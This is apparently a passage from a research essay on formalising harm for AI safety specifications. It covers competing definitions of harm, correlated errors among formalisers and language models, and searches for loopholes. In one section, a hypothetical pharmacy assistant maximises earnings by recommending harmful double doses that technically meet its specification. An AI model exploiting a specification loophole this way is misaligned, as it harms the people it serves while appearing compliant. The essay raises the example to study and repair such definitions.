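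To complete the squeeze, we would need to prove that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. This can't be proved here, because the three disputed cases meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The same is true of some clear harms, such as the double dose with the husband waiting. The informal premises are also less secure than Kreisel's. If a customer asks how much cough medicine will get her high, and the assistant tells her, the sufficient condition may be met, but some people would say that she harmed herself.

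The necessary condition is still useful by itself. If every harm meets it, proving that an assistant's replies never meet it also proves that they never do harm, whatever people decide about the disputed cases. However, the specification also forbids replies that many people consider harmless, such as recommending the best medicine to someone who then has a rare side effect.

It may even be impossible for an assistant to avoid the condition entirely. Suppose a medicine cures most customers but causes a serious and unpredictable side effect in one of every thousand. An assistant that recommends the medicine meets the condition for that one customer. An assistant that says nothing meets it for everybody the medicine would have cured, because a pharmacist would have recommended it. Since no assistant can avoid both outcomes, a developer would have to limit how often the condition is met instead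 of forbidding it altogether. If it is met in at most one conversation in a thousand, then at most one conversation in a thousand involves harm.

### The two 2022 definitions compared

Beckers and colleagues point out a close connection between the two definitions of harm published in 2022. In a deterministic model, each action has exactly one outcome in given circumstances, so the sum in Richens and colleagues' formula has a single term. That term is positive if and only if the default action would have left the person better off. So if we ask only whether there was harm, their original measure becomes a but-for test against the default action.

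The other definition can reproduce this test exactly, because Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility *d* to depend on the circumstances. Let *o* be the actual outcome and *o*\* the outcome that the default action would have produced, and set *d* = *u*(*o*\*) in each situation.

- If Richens and colleagues' measure is positive, then *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*\*) = *d*, so the outcome is below the default. Switching to the default action would have given the better outcome *o*\*, so the causal condition also holds, and the act is a harm (in fact a strict harm).
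- If the measure is 0, then *u*(*o*) ≥ *d*, so the outcome is not below the default and the act is not a harm.

With this choice of *d* the two definitions are equivalent. Beckers and colleagues do not require this choice, however. In their main example of the difference, a doctor prescribes a medicine to a patient with an allergy, and she has a very rare reaction that is far worse than her original illness. They consider it clear that the doctor harmed her.

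Richens and colleagues mention following clinical guidelines as a possible default action. With that default, a doctor who follows the guidelines has taken the default action, so the measure of harm is always 0, however badly her patients react.

Suppose the patient's utility is 0.1 with the reaction and would have been 0.6 without treatment. If the default utility is 0.6, Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the prescription as a strict harm, because 0.1 < 0.6 and withholding the medicine would have avoided the reaction. The definition doesn't require this verdict, because a modeller who set the default utility at 0.1 would find no strict harm.

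Richens and colleagues could also count the reaction as harm by making "no treatment" the default, which would give a measure of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. That choice fits their distinction between a drug's harm and a doctor's negligence, and a rare side effect of the best medicine is marked as disputed in the pharmacy list, so the case doesn't clearly refute their definition.

But if a safety specification uses guidelines as the default, a robot doctor that follows them is provably harmless even if the guidelines recommend a medicine that kills one patient in ten.

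Beckers and colleagues also identify where their definition of strict harm disagrees with the counterfactual comparative account, which uses the but-for test without any default. Suppose the actual outcome is below the default utility, and consider one alternative action. If the alternative would have led to a better outcome, both definitions count the act as harm. If it would have led to a worse one, neither does. They can disagree only when the alternative would have left the person equally well off.

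The definitions disagree in this way about the heart attack before the cannonball. In another such case, an agent has to choose which of two children will live, and values either child's survival equally. She saves the first. Choosing the second would have been no better for her, so under the comparative account the choice did not harm her. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and suppose that she chooses the second, both live, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the choice strictly harmed her. This verdict is hard to accept, because neither of her options could have saved both children. A survey meant to choose between the definitions should concentrate on ties like these, since the proof shows that the other cases, where outcomes are below the default, cannot help.

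### Do interventionist and counterfactual harm agree?

Another comparison led to a published dispute. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare the counterfactual and interventionist definitions of harm used in the tuberculosis example. Their interventionist definition averages over patients who share the relevant features, roughly those that a doctor can measure beforehand and for which she knows whether treatment helps or hurts on average.

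The interventionist and counterfactual definitions of harm are not equivalent. If a drug saves ten patients in a hundred and kills ten others, the death rate is the same with and without it. The drug therefore causes no interventionist harm, but the ten patients it kills suffer counterfactual harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the choice affects decisions. Suppose another drug saves 30 patients in every hundred and kills 10. A doctor who only wants to minimise deaths will prescribe it. A doctor who considers causing a death more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one will withhold it, and 20 more patients in every hundred will die. Supporters of the second policy may accept this because they think killing is worse than failing to save. But no trial could distinguish this drug from one that saves 20 and kills nobody, since the death rates would be the same.

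The definitions agree in one special case. American courts ask whether a patient would have been unhurt "but for" the doctor's treatment, which sounds counterfactual. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that courts hold doctors liable only when the answer is certainly yes. This is so exactly when all such patients would be hurt with the treatment and none would be hurt without it. An experiment can measure both rates.

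Mueller and Pearl (2021) defend the counterfactual approach in *Personalized Decision Making*. They argue that combining a trial with observations of patients who choose their own treatment gives information about individuals, and so leads to better decisions than the trial alone. In a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article, they object to leaving counterfactuals out of decisions and give an example in which, they claim, only a counterfactual analysis detects a harmful treatment.

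The figures come from Mueller and Pearl's 2023 paper, also called *Personalized Decision Making*, and concern a made-up drug for a deadly disease. The numbers that Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, report for men imply the following deaths per 1,000:

| | 700 men who would choose the drug | 300 men who would not | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
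| Deaths if all take it | 210 | 300 | 510 |
| Deaths if none take it | 700 | 90 | 790 |

The trial gives only totals, which make the drug look beneficial because it reduces deaths by 28 percentage points. Observations outside the trial show 210 deaths among men who chose the drug and 90 among those who did not. If all 1,000 men took the drug, 510 would die. Of these, 210 are men who would choose it, so the other 300 are men who would not. Similarly, if none took it, 790 would die. Of these, 90 are men who would not choose it, so the other 700 are men who would.

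The drug would therefore kill at least 300 − 90 = 210 of the men who would not choose it, which is counterfactual harm to 21% of all men. Mueller and Pearl concluded that the interventionist analysis does not detect this harm, because the drug's average effect in the trial is good. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison was unfair, because only the counterfactual analysis used the observations outside the trial. If a doctor asks a man whether he would choose the drug, the man's answer is a relevant feature. Among men who would not choose it, the drug raises the death rate from 30% to 100%, which is interventionist harm.

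Sarvet and Stensrud then prove a more general result. The data imply that some counterfactual harm occurs if and only if they imply that some interventionist harm occurs, either in the whole group or, when observations from outside the trial are available, among the patients who would choose the treatment or among those who would not. In a trial alone, the change in the death rate equals the share of patients the treatment kills minus the share it saves. So if the rate rises, the treatment must kill some patients, and if it doesn't, the data are compatible with the treatment killing nobody. With the extra observations, the same reasoning applies to each group separately.

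The result requires several assumptions:

- There are two treatments and two outcomes, such as living and dying.
- A patient's outcome under the treatment she receives is, on average, the same as it would be if someone assigned that treatment to her.
- The trial assigns treatments at random.
- Patients outside the trial receive the treatment they intend to take.
- Patients inside and outside the trial are alike, both in how they would respond and in what they would choose.

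The last assumption may often fail, because people who volunteer for a trial can differ from those who do not. The limit to two outcomes also matters, because with more than two, the two analyses can disagree about the same data. In the tuberculosis example, the data reveal counterfactual harm but no interventionist harm from replacing no treatment with weak antibiotics.

Even with two outcomes, the theorem is about detecting harm, while a proof of harmlessness has to rule it out. The trial of 1,000 men shows that the drug lowers the death rate, which is enough to prove it harmless under the interventionist definition. But the results are also consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none of the men to 210 of them, the number who would survive without it, so the trial can't prove the drug harmless under the counterfactual definition.

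## How much agreement between separate formalisations is worth

Suppose two researchers each write a definition of harm, and somebody proves the definitions equivalent. The proof doesn't establish that either definition is adequate, but the agreement is some evidence that both are. There are many ways to get harm wrong, and it would be a coincidence if two people working separately had chosen the same one. The evidence is weaker the more likely they were to make the same mistake.

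### Working out the probability

Call a formalisation right if it captures what people meant, and assume for now that only one meaning is right, so that two right formalisations are always equivalent. Let *b* be the probability that both formalisers are right, *w* the probability that both are wrong, and *c* the probability that two wrong formalisations are equivalent. They agree if both are right or if both make equivalent mistakes, so

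P(right | agree) = *b* / (*b* + *w* × *c*).

Suppose each of two formalisers is right half the time, independently of the other, and when both are wrong, they make the same mistake one time in ten (*c* = 0.1). The probability that both are right is *b* = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that both are wrong, *w*, is also 0.25, so the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is *w* × *c* = 0.025. Agreement therefore raises confidence in their formalisation from 0.50 to 0.25 / 0.275, or about 0.91.

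Now suppose that 30% of the time both formalisers inherit the same mistake, perhaps from a textbook. In the other 70% they work independently, and each must be right in 0.5 / 0.7 = 71.4% of those cases to be right half the time overall.

| | No inherited mistake | Mistake inherited 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.5² = 0.250 | 0.7 × 0.714² = 0.357 |
| Both inherit the mistake | 0 | 0.300 |
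| Separate mistakes that coincide | 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.7 × 0.286² × 0.1 = 0.006 |
| They agree (sum of the above) | 0.275 | 0.663 |
| Right, given that they agree | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Each formaliser is as reliable as before, but their agreement is now almost no evidence that they are right. They also agree more than twice as often, which could easily reassure someone who didn't know about the textbook. Even if both inherit the same mistake only 5% of the time, the probability that they are right when they agree falls from 0.91 to 0.79.

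Adding formalisers can make things worse. If three independent formalisers agree, and a third mistake also matches the first with probability 0.1, confidence rises to 0.99. If all three inherit the same mistake 30% of the time, their agreement gives 0.46, which is less than the 0.50 we started with. Three people seldom all get a hard problem right separately, whereas an inherited mistake always produces agreement. (Real problems vary in difficulty, and unanimous answers to easy ones are usually right.)

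The formula also gives a high probability only if the formalisers are fairly reliable. Suppose each is independently right one time in ten, and when both are wrong, their mistakes coincide one time in ten. Then *b* = 0.01 and *w* × *c* = 0.081, so the probability that two agreeing formalisations are right is only 0.11. Nobody knows how often attempts to formalise harm succeed, but the record of counterexamples doesn't suggest a high rate.

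### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that language models have revived interest by making extra versions easy to produce. The method was supposed to work because independently written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

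Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked from a single requirements document to write 27 programs that decided from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

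The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

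Contact between students probably doesn't explain the failures shared across two universities. A more likely explanation is that students overlooked the same difficult cases. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one student forgot about 180. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Keeping formalisers apart prevents them from copying each other, but they can still overlook the same difficult case.

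The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment rejected only the assumption that programs fail independently, and reports that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs reached the same conclusion. In Knight and Leveson's figures, voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a majority of three. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been several hundred.

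They also found that programs could fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Likewise, two definitions of harm may be written in entirely different terms and still give the same wrong verdict, so anyone comparing them has to check their verdicts as well as their formulas.

### Language models that share mistakes

Asking several language models is the cheapest way to get several formalisations, but their mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among three wrong options would match one third of the time. With *b* and *w* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.6, the formula gives 0.63.

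Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In this dataset, after allowing for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies, so shared mistakes may remain a problem as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to pick out the correct answer.

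These figures come from questions with a short list of possible answers. A formal specification can be wrong in many more ways, so two wrong specifications should match less often.

### Formalising in two languages

Dai and colleagues measured how often wrong specifications coincide and tried to make this happen less often. In their example, which asks for the largest position at which a list decreases, a vote among the 30 samples would have chosen the wrong specification over the right one by eight to five. More samples would probably not help, since each sample was more likely to produce the wrong specification than the right one.

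Their remedy is to have the model formalise the request in two specially built languages, which they call contrapuntal after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. Both languages must be able to express the intended specification, but no structure-preserving translation may connect the right specifications in one with those in the other. Such a translation would rename the parts of a formula without changing their arrangement.

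The two languages are meant to make the model work out the formula again, because a model that can just rename the parts of its first answer is likely to repeat any mistake in it. For example, suppose the formula is "if *p* then *q*". If the first language has the constructs "if *p* then …" and *q*, the formula has two parts. If the second has "if … then …", *p* and *q*, the formula has three parts there, and no renaming can turn two parts into three. Adding "if … then *q*" to the second language would let it express the formula in two parts as well, and a renaming would then be possible.

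The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes ten ordinary formalisations of the request, called seeds.
2. A solver cuts the seeds into fragments and builds two languages from them. Every seed must be expressible in both languages, but with a different arrangement of parts.
3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. The system accepts a formalisation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

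The seeds stand in for the intended specification, which only the user knows. Dai and colleagues tried the method on short Python tasks (HumanEval+) and harder competition problems (LiveCodeBench), using two comparatively small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. They judged each specification by whether it accepted right outputs and rejected those of faulty programs. In relative terms, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher on HumanEval+ and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench than with the strongest of three alternatives, which included voting. Between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and the task set, even under a criterion that allowed some solver time-outs.

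The method achieves this partly by accepting specifications for far fewer tasks, 30% in HumanEval+ and 9% in LiveCodeBench, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. The initial samples contained a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. For a safety specification, leaving the result unresolved is usually better than accepting a wrong formula.

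To test whether the special languages mattered, Dai and colleagues split the seeds at random into two halves and built one language from each, without requiring different arrangements. The share of correct specifications fell by 15%, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally. The choice of languages therefore matters, but we can't conclude that the different arrangements caused the improvement, because the weaker version also dropped the requirement that both languages express every seed.

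A direct measurement suggests a smaller effect on shared mistakes. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the proportion that were equivalent fell from 25.2% in a single language to 21.9% across the two languages on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. If we use these figures as *c* in the formula and still assume the formalisers are right half the time, agreement is worth 0.82 instead of 0.80 on HumanEval+ and 0.95 instead of 0.91 on LiveCodeBench. Some of the method's gains may therefore come from its other features, such as letting the model reuse good parts of bad answers.

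The two languages share their seeds, and the same model writes in both. In 39% of the method's 216 failures, it accepted a wrong specification, mostly on tasks where no seed was right. If every seed reflects a misreading of the request, rearranging the seeds' parts is unlikely to correct that misreading.

Dai and colleagues' solver can compare two formulas because both are about integers and arrays with fixed meanings. Definitions of harm are harder to compare. If one uses a default action and another uses a default utility, someone must first decide how the defaults correspond. The two 2022 definitions of harm are equivalent under one such choice, but if the choice was made to produce agreement, the agreement isn't evidence that the definitions are right.

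### Why definitions of harm and honesty may share mistakes

Published definitions of a safety notion can depend on each other in at least four ways.

| Source of dependence | How it spreads mistakes | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same stock of examples | Authors adjust their definitions to the same cases and miss the same gaps | Give each formaliser different cases, for example from hospital complaints or court records |
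| The same formalism | Whatever the formalism cannot express is missing from every definition | Have one formaliser work in a different framework, and list the distinctions that each leaves out |
| Shared authors, or contact between authors | One person's assumptions enter both definitions | Recruit separate people, record what they have read, and fix their drafts before they meet |
| The same language model | The model repeats its most likely misreading | Include people as well as models, and measure how many mistakes they share |

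The two definitions of harm from 2022 show the first three. Both papers use structural causal models, and both discuss pre-emption and the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues explain in a footnote that one of them attended a talk by Richens on these issues, and that it motivated them to look carefully at harm. This is normal in research, but it means the second definition was not independent of the first, so it is weak evidence for the features they share, such as the use of a default or the absence of any term for what the agent knew. *Quantifying Harm* is even weaker evidence for the second definition, because it has the same three authors as the paper that proposed that definition.

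Discussion between formalisers also helps, because criticism removes mistakes. Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues, for example, have criticised each other's definitions. Suppose discussion removes every mistake that two formalisers make separately, but leaves a mistake they both inherited 30% of the time. Each would be right 70% of the time instead of 50%, but they would always agree, so their agreement wouldn't raise the probability that they are right above 70%. Formalisers can correct mistakes and still learn from their agreement if they write their definitions separately, record how far they agree, and only then discuss them.

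Using different notations doesn't make formalisations independent if the same person wrote them all. Knight and Leveson mention earlier experiments by Kelly and Avizienis in which one person wrote the specifications in three languages, and comment that the specifications' independence was "syntactic only". An organisation that asks one engineer to define harm in both a causal model and a logic of obligation would have the same problem.

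The published definitions of honesty differ more in form. Friedl and colleagues use causal diagrams, Sakama and colleagues use a modal logic, and Icard and colleagues use sets of believed statements. All three count Pablo's accidentally true statement about the cemetery as dishonest or a lie. This is better evidence than the similar agreement between the two definitions of harm, because no single formalism forced the result. The three definitions aren't fully independent either, since the idea that lying depends on what the speaker believes, rather than on what is true, was already common in philosophy.

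We can also measure dependence using Knight and Leveson's method. Suppose two definitions are each wrong on 10 of 100 clear held-out cases. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about one case. If both are wrong on eight, their agreement on further cases is weak evidence that they are right.

Measuring how often two definitions are wrong together works only for fairly common mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. They also find the arguments for this assumption too weak to make it an axiom. To be 95% confident that two definitions are wrong together on fewer than one case in a million, someone would need about three million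 random cases without a joint mistake, which is more than people can judge.

### What a disagreement shows

If only one meaning is right, a disagreement proves that at least one formalisation is wrong, however much the formalisers depend on each other. It doesn't prove that either is right. The independent formalisers in the example disagree 72.5% of the time, and both are wrong in 31% of those disagreements. Even after one of the two formalisations is refuted, the probability that the other is right is only 0.53.

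Formalisations may disagree even though nobody made a mistake, because the request is ambiguous or the formalisers had different purposes. Dai and colleagues found an ambiguous request by accident. The task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, and the description did not cover the case where the word to look for is empty. For that case, eight of ten formalisations in one contrapuntal language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Using only one language would have hidden the gap, because the model was largely consistent within each.

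To understand a disagreement between formalisations, one first needs a case on which they differ. For program specifications, a solver can often produce one. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently and asks the user about them. If the user asks for the elements shared by two lists, the system might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" wants each shared element only once. In a small study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

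For definitions of harm, the case will be a story, and a few questions about it help separate the possible causes:

- **Do the definitions still disagree when they get the same inputs?** In the example of the two treatments, the two papers compared patients with different alternatives, so they gave different figures for the harm of treatment 1. Before blaming either definition, the author should try the same comparison in both.
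- **Does the verdict change when people know its purpose?** Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a severe allergic reaction. People may say that the prescription harmed the patient if they are recording side effects, and that the doctor did nothing wrong if they are deciding whether to punish her. The two purposes then need separate definitions.
- **Do people who know the purpose still divide?** If they do, and each side can see how the other reads the request, it is ambiguous. Someone with the authority to do so has to choose a reading and write it down.
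- **Do they firmly give the same verdict?** Then any definition that gives the opposite verdict is wrong about the case.

The officer who stays on the bank while an enemy shoots his drowning soldier is a good candidate for the last category. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. That is a fault in the definition if people who have read neither paper firmly say he didn't.

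People who didn't write the definitions have to answer these questions. A language model asked to explain a conflict between two formalisations it produced may only repeat its misreading. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another's answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

### When the notion has no exact boundary

So far we have assumed that a formalisation is either right or wrong. For harm, this makes sense in clear cases, where almost everyone gives the same verdict. But if people's use of the word doesn't settle whether giving someone a truthful but distressing diagnosis counts as harm, then neither verdict is right, and agreement between two definitions can't make their shared verdict more likely to be right.

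One view is that agreement then shows robustness to modelling choices. Suppose several definitions use different defaults, utility scales and ways of handling backup causes, and all of them classify the diagnosis as harmless. A developer who has no principled way to choose between them does not need to, at least for this case. But agreement shows robustness only to the choices that vary between the definitions. The two 2022 definitions both count the heart attack before the cannonball as harm, but only if the modeller keeps the cannonball from killing the man, so their agreement does not show that the verdict would hold if the modeller chose otherwise. Similarly, definitions that all require a loss of welfare cannot show whether someone can suffer harm without one, however many of them agree.

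The other view is that agreement may show only a shared convention. For example, two hospitals may both count deaths within thirty days of an operation because one copied the other's form. Their agreement is useful because it makes their figures comparable, but thirty days is no more correct than thirty-one. If definitions of harm agree on disputed cases for a similar reason, a proof based on them shows that a system follows the convention. That might satisfy a regulator, but a customer who doesn't know the convention would learn much less from the proof than the word "harmless" suggests.

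Having nurses, lawyers or people from another research tradition write the definitions would help distinguish the two views. Agreement should weaken if it comes from a convention among researchers, and survive if it reflects robustness. Agreement that survived every such change could still be a convention, but one shared by all competent speakers, which for an ordinary word is hard to distinguish from its meaning. The objection is therefore strongest when only a small group shares the convention. Leaving out what the agent knew may be a convention of this kind, since both 2022 definitions do it and neither paper tests whether other people would.

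## Searching for behaviour that meets the definition but violates the notion

A definition of harm can classify nearly every case correctly and still fail when a system picks whichever allowed behaviour scores highest on some objective. People who write test cases mostly think of ordinary behaviour, but the highest-scoring behaviour may be one that nobody would think of.

Suppose a definition wrongly allows one behaviour in a thousand. Twenty test cases drawn at random will include none of these mistakes about 98% of the time. A system that checks 10,000 random behaviours has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all.

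How often the system then chooses a mistake depends on the objective. If the mistakes score no better than other behaviours, it will choose one about once in a thousand times. But people usually write rules against behaviour that somebody would gain from. For example, a shop that advises double doses sells more painkillers. When harm raises the score, the harmful behaviours that the definition misses will be among the highest-scoring ones it allows, and the system will choose one nearly every time.

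Harm can also rise steeply just before the optimum. In Richens and colleagues' model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest expected effect halves the expected harm and reduces the expected effect by only 0.2%. An optimiser that ignores harm still chooses the higher dose. Richens and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

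### How to search

A developer can look for such behaviour before anyone relies on the definition, by doing the optimisation herself in a small model:

1. Build a model with the system's possible behaviours and their consequences, and choose an objective *J*.
2. Among the behaviours *S* that the specification allows, find the one that maximises *J*.
3. Describe that behaviour and its consequences to people who know the informal notion but have not seen the formula.
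4. If they reject it, revise the definition and search again.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask the pharmacy assistant how much of a painkiller to take. The assistant earns £1 if it recommends the right dose and £2 if it recommends a double dose, which damages the liver. Without a reply, 990 would take the right dose and 10 a double dose. The objective is earnings, and the specification is that no reply may leave a customer in worse health than if the assistant had not replied.

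The best allowed behaviour is to recommend the right dose to the 990 and the double dose to the ten. It earns £1,010, compared with £1,000 for recommending the right dose to everybody. It meets the specification because the ten would have damaged their livers anyway.

The author could add to the definition that a reply must not cause an injury, even one the customer would have suffered anyway. But some customers who ask only for the painkiller's price may already take a medicine that reacts badly with it. If the model does not count omissions as causes, the best allowed behaviour is to quote the price without mentioning the reaction. Requiring every warning a customer is entitled to would rule this out, but the next search might find an assistant that puts the warning after forty trivial ones.

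Once a case has prompted a revision, it can't serve as independent evidence for the revised definition. The new definition handles the ten customers correctly because its author wrote it to do so, and this doesn't show that it handles customers she hasn't considered. The case moves to the main list, as a held-out case does once it has been used, and new evidence has to come from a new search, ideally with another objective or a model that somebody else built. Revisions can also make the definition too strict, so the author should check each time that it still allows the behaviour people want.

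An acceptable highest-scoring behaviour is weaker evidence for the definition than an unacceptable one is against it. It shows only that the best allowed behaviour is fine for one objective in one model, and a system that has a different objective or optimises imperfectly may choose something else from *S*. Inspecting the ten highest-scoring behaviours instead of one helps. The model must also include the relevant facts. Without a variable for what customers would do if they got no reply, the ten customers would be indistinguishable from the others.

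### The assistant paradox

Richens and colleagues work through an example in which a cautious-sounding objective leads to a strange choice. Alice invests $80 and expects to get back an amount *Y*, which is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The amount can be negative, in which case she owes money. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

- Scale the investment by a factor *K* between 0 and 20, so that she gets *KY*.
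- Make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, so that she gets *Y* + 10.
- Cancel the investment, so that she gets her $80 back.

An agent that maximises the expected return chooses *K* = 20, which gives $2,000 on average. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance of the return. Scaling by a factor *K* gives a score of 100*K* − 10,000*K*²λ. The best factor is *K* = 1/(200λ), if this is at most 20, and it gives a score of 1/(4λ).

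| Option | Score | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale by the best *K* | 1/(4λ) | 125 | 83.3 | 62.5 |
| Add $10 | 110 − 10,000λ | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Cancel | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The risk-averse agent never adds the $10, whatever the value of λ. Adding it beats cancelling the investment only when λ is below 0.003, and in that range scaling up the investment beats both. The agent scales up the investment when λ is below 0.003125 and cancels it when λ is above that. Yet adding the $10 would make Alice $10 richer in every possible case. The agent doesn't add it because the variance of *Y* + 10 includes all the variation in the market, and the objective does not distinguish losses that the agent causes from losses that would have happened anyway.

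A harm-averse agent maximises the expected return minus its harm aversion, λ, times the expected harm. Richens and colleagues take leaving the investment alone (*K* = 1) as the default action. Adding $10 then does no harm and scores 110. Scaling up the investment makes Alice worse off only when *Y* is negative, and the expected harm is $8.33 for each unit of *K* above 1. With *K* = 20 the score is 2,000 − 158.3λ, which exceeds 110 when λ is below about 11.9. The agent therefore multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below that value and adds the $10 when λ is above it.

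Richens and colleagues prove a general result behind the example. If an objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and the user's utility meets a mild condition, some change in the outcome probabilities will make the objective lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Harm is needless if another action has at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. In the drug model, for example, a risk-averse agent at first chooses lower, less harmful doses. If untreated patients' symptoms become more variable, it chooses higher doses that do more harm and less good.

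"Harm" in this theorem means harm as their measure defines it, which depends on the default. The table below applies the measure to Alice's investment with two other defaults as well.

| Default action | Choice if λ is low | Choice if λ is high | Choice if the specification allows no expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | Multiply by 20 | Add $10 | Add $10 |
| Cancel | Multiply by 20 | Cancel | Cancel |
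| Multiply by 20 | Multiply by 20 | Multiply by 20 | Multiply by 20 |

If cancelling is the default, the agent switches from multiplying to cancelling at a λ of about 10.7 and never adds the $10. Richens and colleagues criticise the risk-averse agent for the same behaviour. If multiplying by 20 is the default, no amount of harm aversion changes the agent's choice, because multiplying has the highest expected return and the default does no harm by definition.

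Leaving the investment alone seems the natural default because Alice chose it. But a general rule such as "the default is whatever the person had before the action" doesn't clearly lead to that default, because Alice had an investment before the assistant acted but $80 before she invested, and the rule doesn't specify which action counts.

Even with the natural default, someone should inspect the behaviour that scores best. At λ = 10, the agent counts each dollar of harm ten times but still multiplies the investment by 20. This leaves a 16% chance that Alice ends up in debt, and when she does, she owes about $1,050 on average.

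### An argument from information theory

If each search turns up another gap, perhaps no specification of harm can ever be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this. Let *O* be the true verdict on a situation, harmful or not, and let *X* be what the specification encodes. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults the specification. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit, the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. The mutual information MI(*O*; *X*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that

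MI(*O*; *X*) < H(*O*).

In the proof, harm is external to the specification, so *O* contains information that *X* lacks. Perfect capture would contradict this because it would require *X* to determine *O*.

In information theory, MI(*O*; *X*) cannot exceed H(*O*), and the two are equal exactly when *X* determines *O*. So the theorem holds only if *X* does not determine *O*, which the first step assumes. People settle what counts as harm independently of any specification, but this does not by itself imply that a specification must miss something. For example, whether a list is in ascending order also doesn't depend on anyone's specification, yet a one-line formula captures it exactly.

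In a later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) derives the inequality from the externality of harm and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. The theorem shows only that the specification contains no more information than its source, so the claim that it contains less still rests on externality. Young assumes the conclusion about adequacy at the start.

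Young's point about disagreement is better. If only half of all speakers count distress as harm, no single definition can match what everyone means. Young calls this spread of meanings semantic entropy, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment while this entropy is above zero. But someone writing a definition can choose one meaning for a stated purpose and say whose judgement counts. The definition can then be adequate for that meaning, though a proof that uses it will not reassure people who mean something else.

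Young also proposes the ratio MI(*O*; *X*)/H(*O*) as a measure of how well aligned a system is, but it would be a poor test of a definition. If a specification labels every harmful act "safe" and every safe act "harmful", its labels still determine the true verdicts, so its ratio is 1, the best possible.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues from three philosophical premises that a fixed specification of human values is not enough for robust alignment:

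- **Facts do not settle values.** Records of what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Someone may pick an answer out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record looks the same.
- **Values are plural.** Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single utility function can rank all outcomes correctly.
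- **Concepts change as AI systems operate.** A system may have a rule to get users' consent, which at first means explicit approval. If the system later wins their trust so thoroughly that they approve things they would once have refused, explicit approval is no longer enough, but the rule still requires nothing more.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedy for each problem relies on something that another premise rules out. For example, a developer could keep several objectives instead of one, but the meaning of those objectives may change while the system is in use. The argument applies only to "closed" specifications, which stop changing in response to what they govern, and Spizzirri accepts that these are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. He also concedes that he has not shown that every conceivable closed approach must fail.

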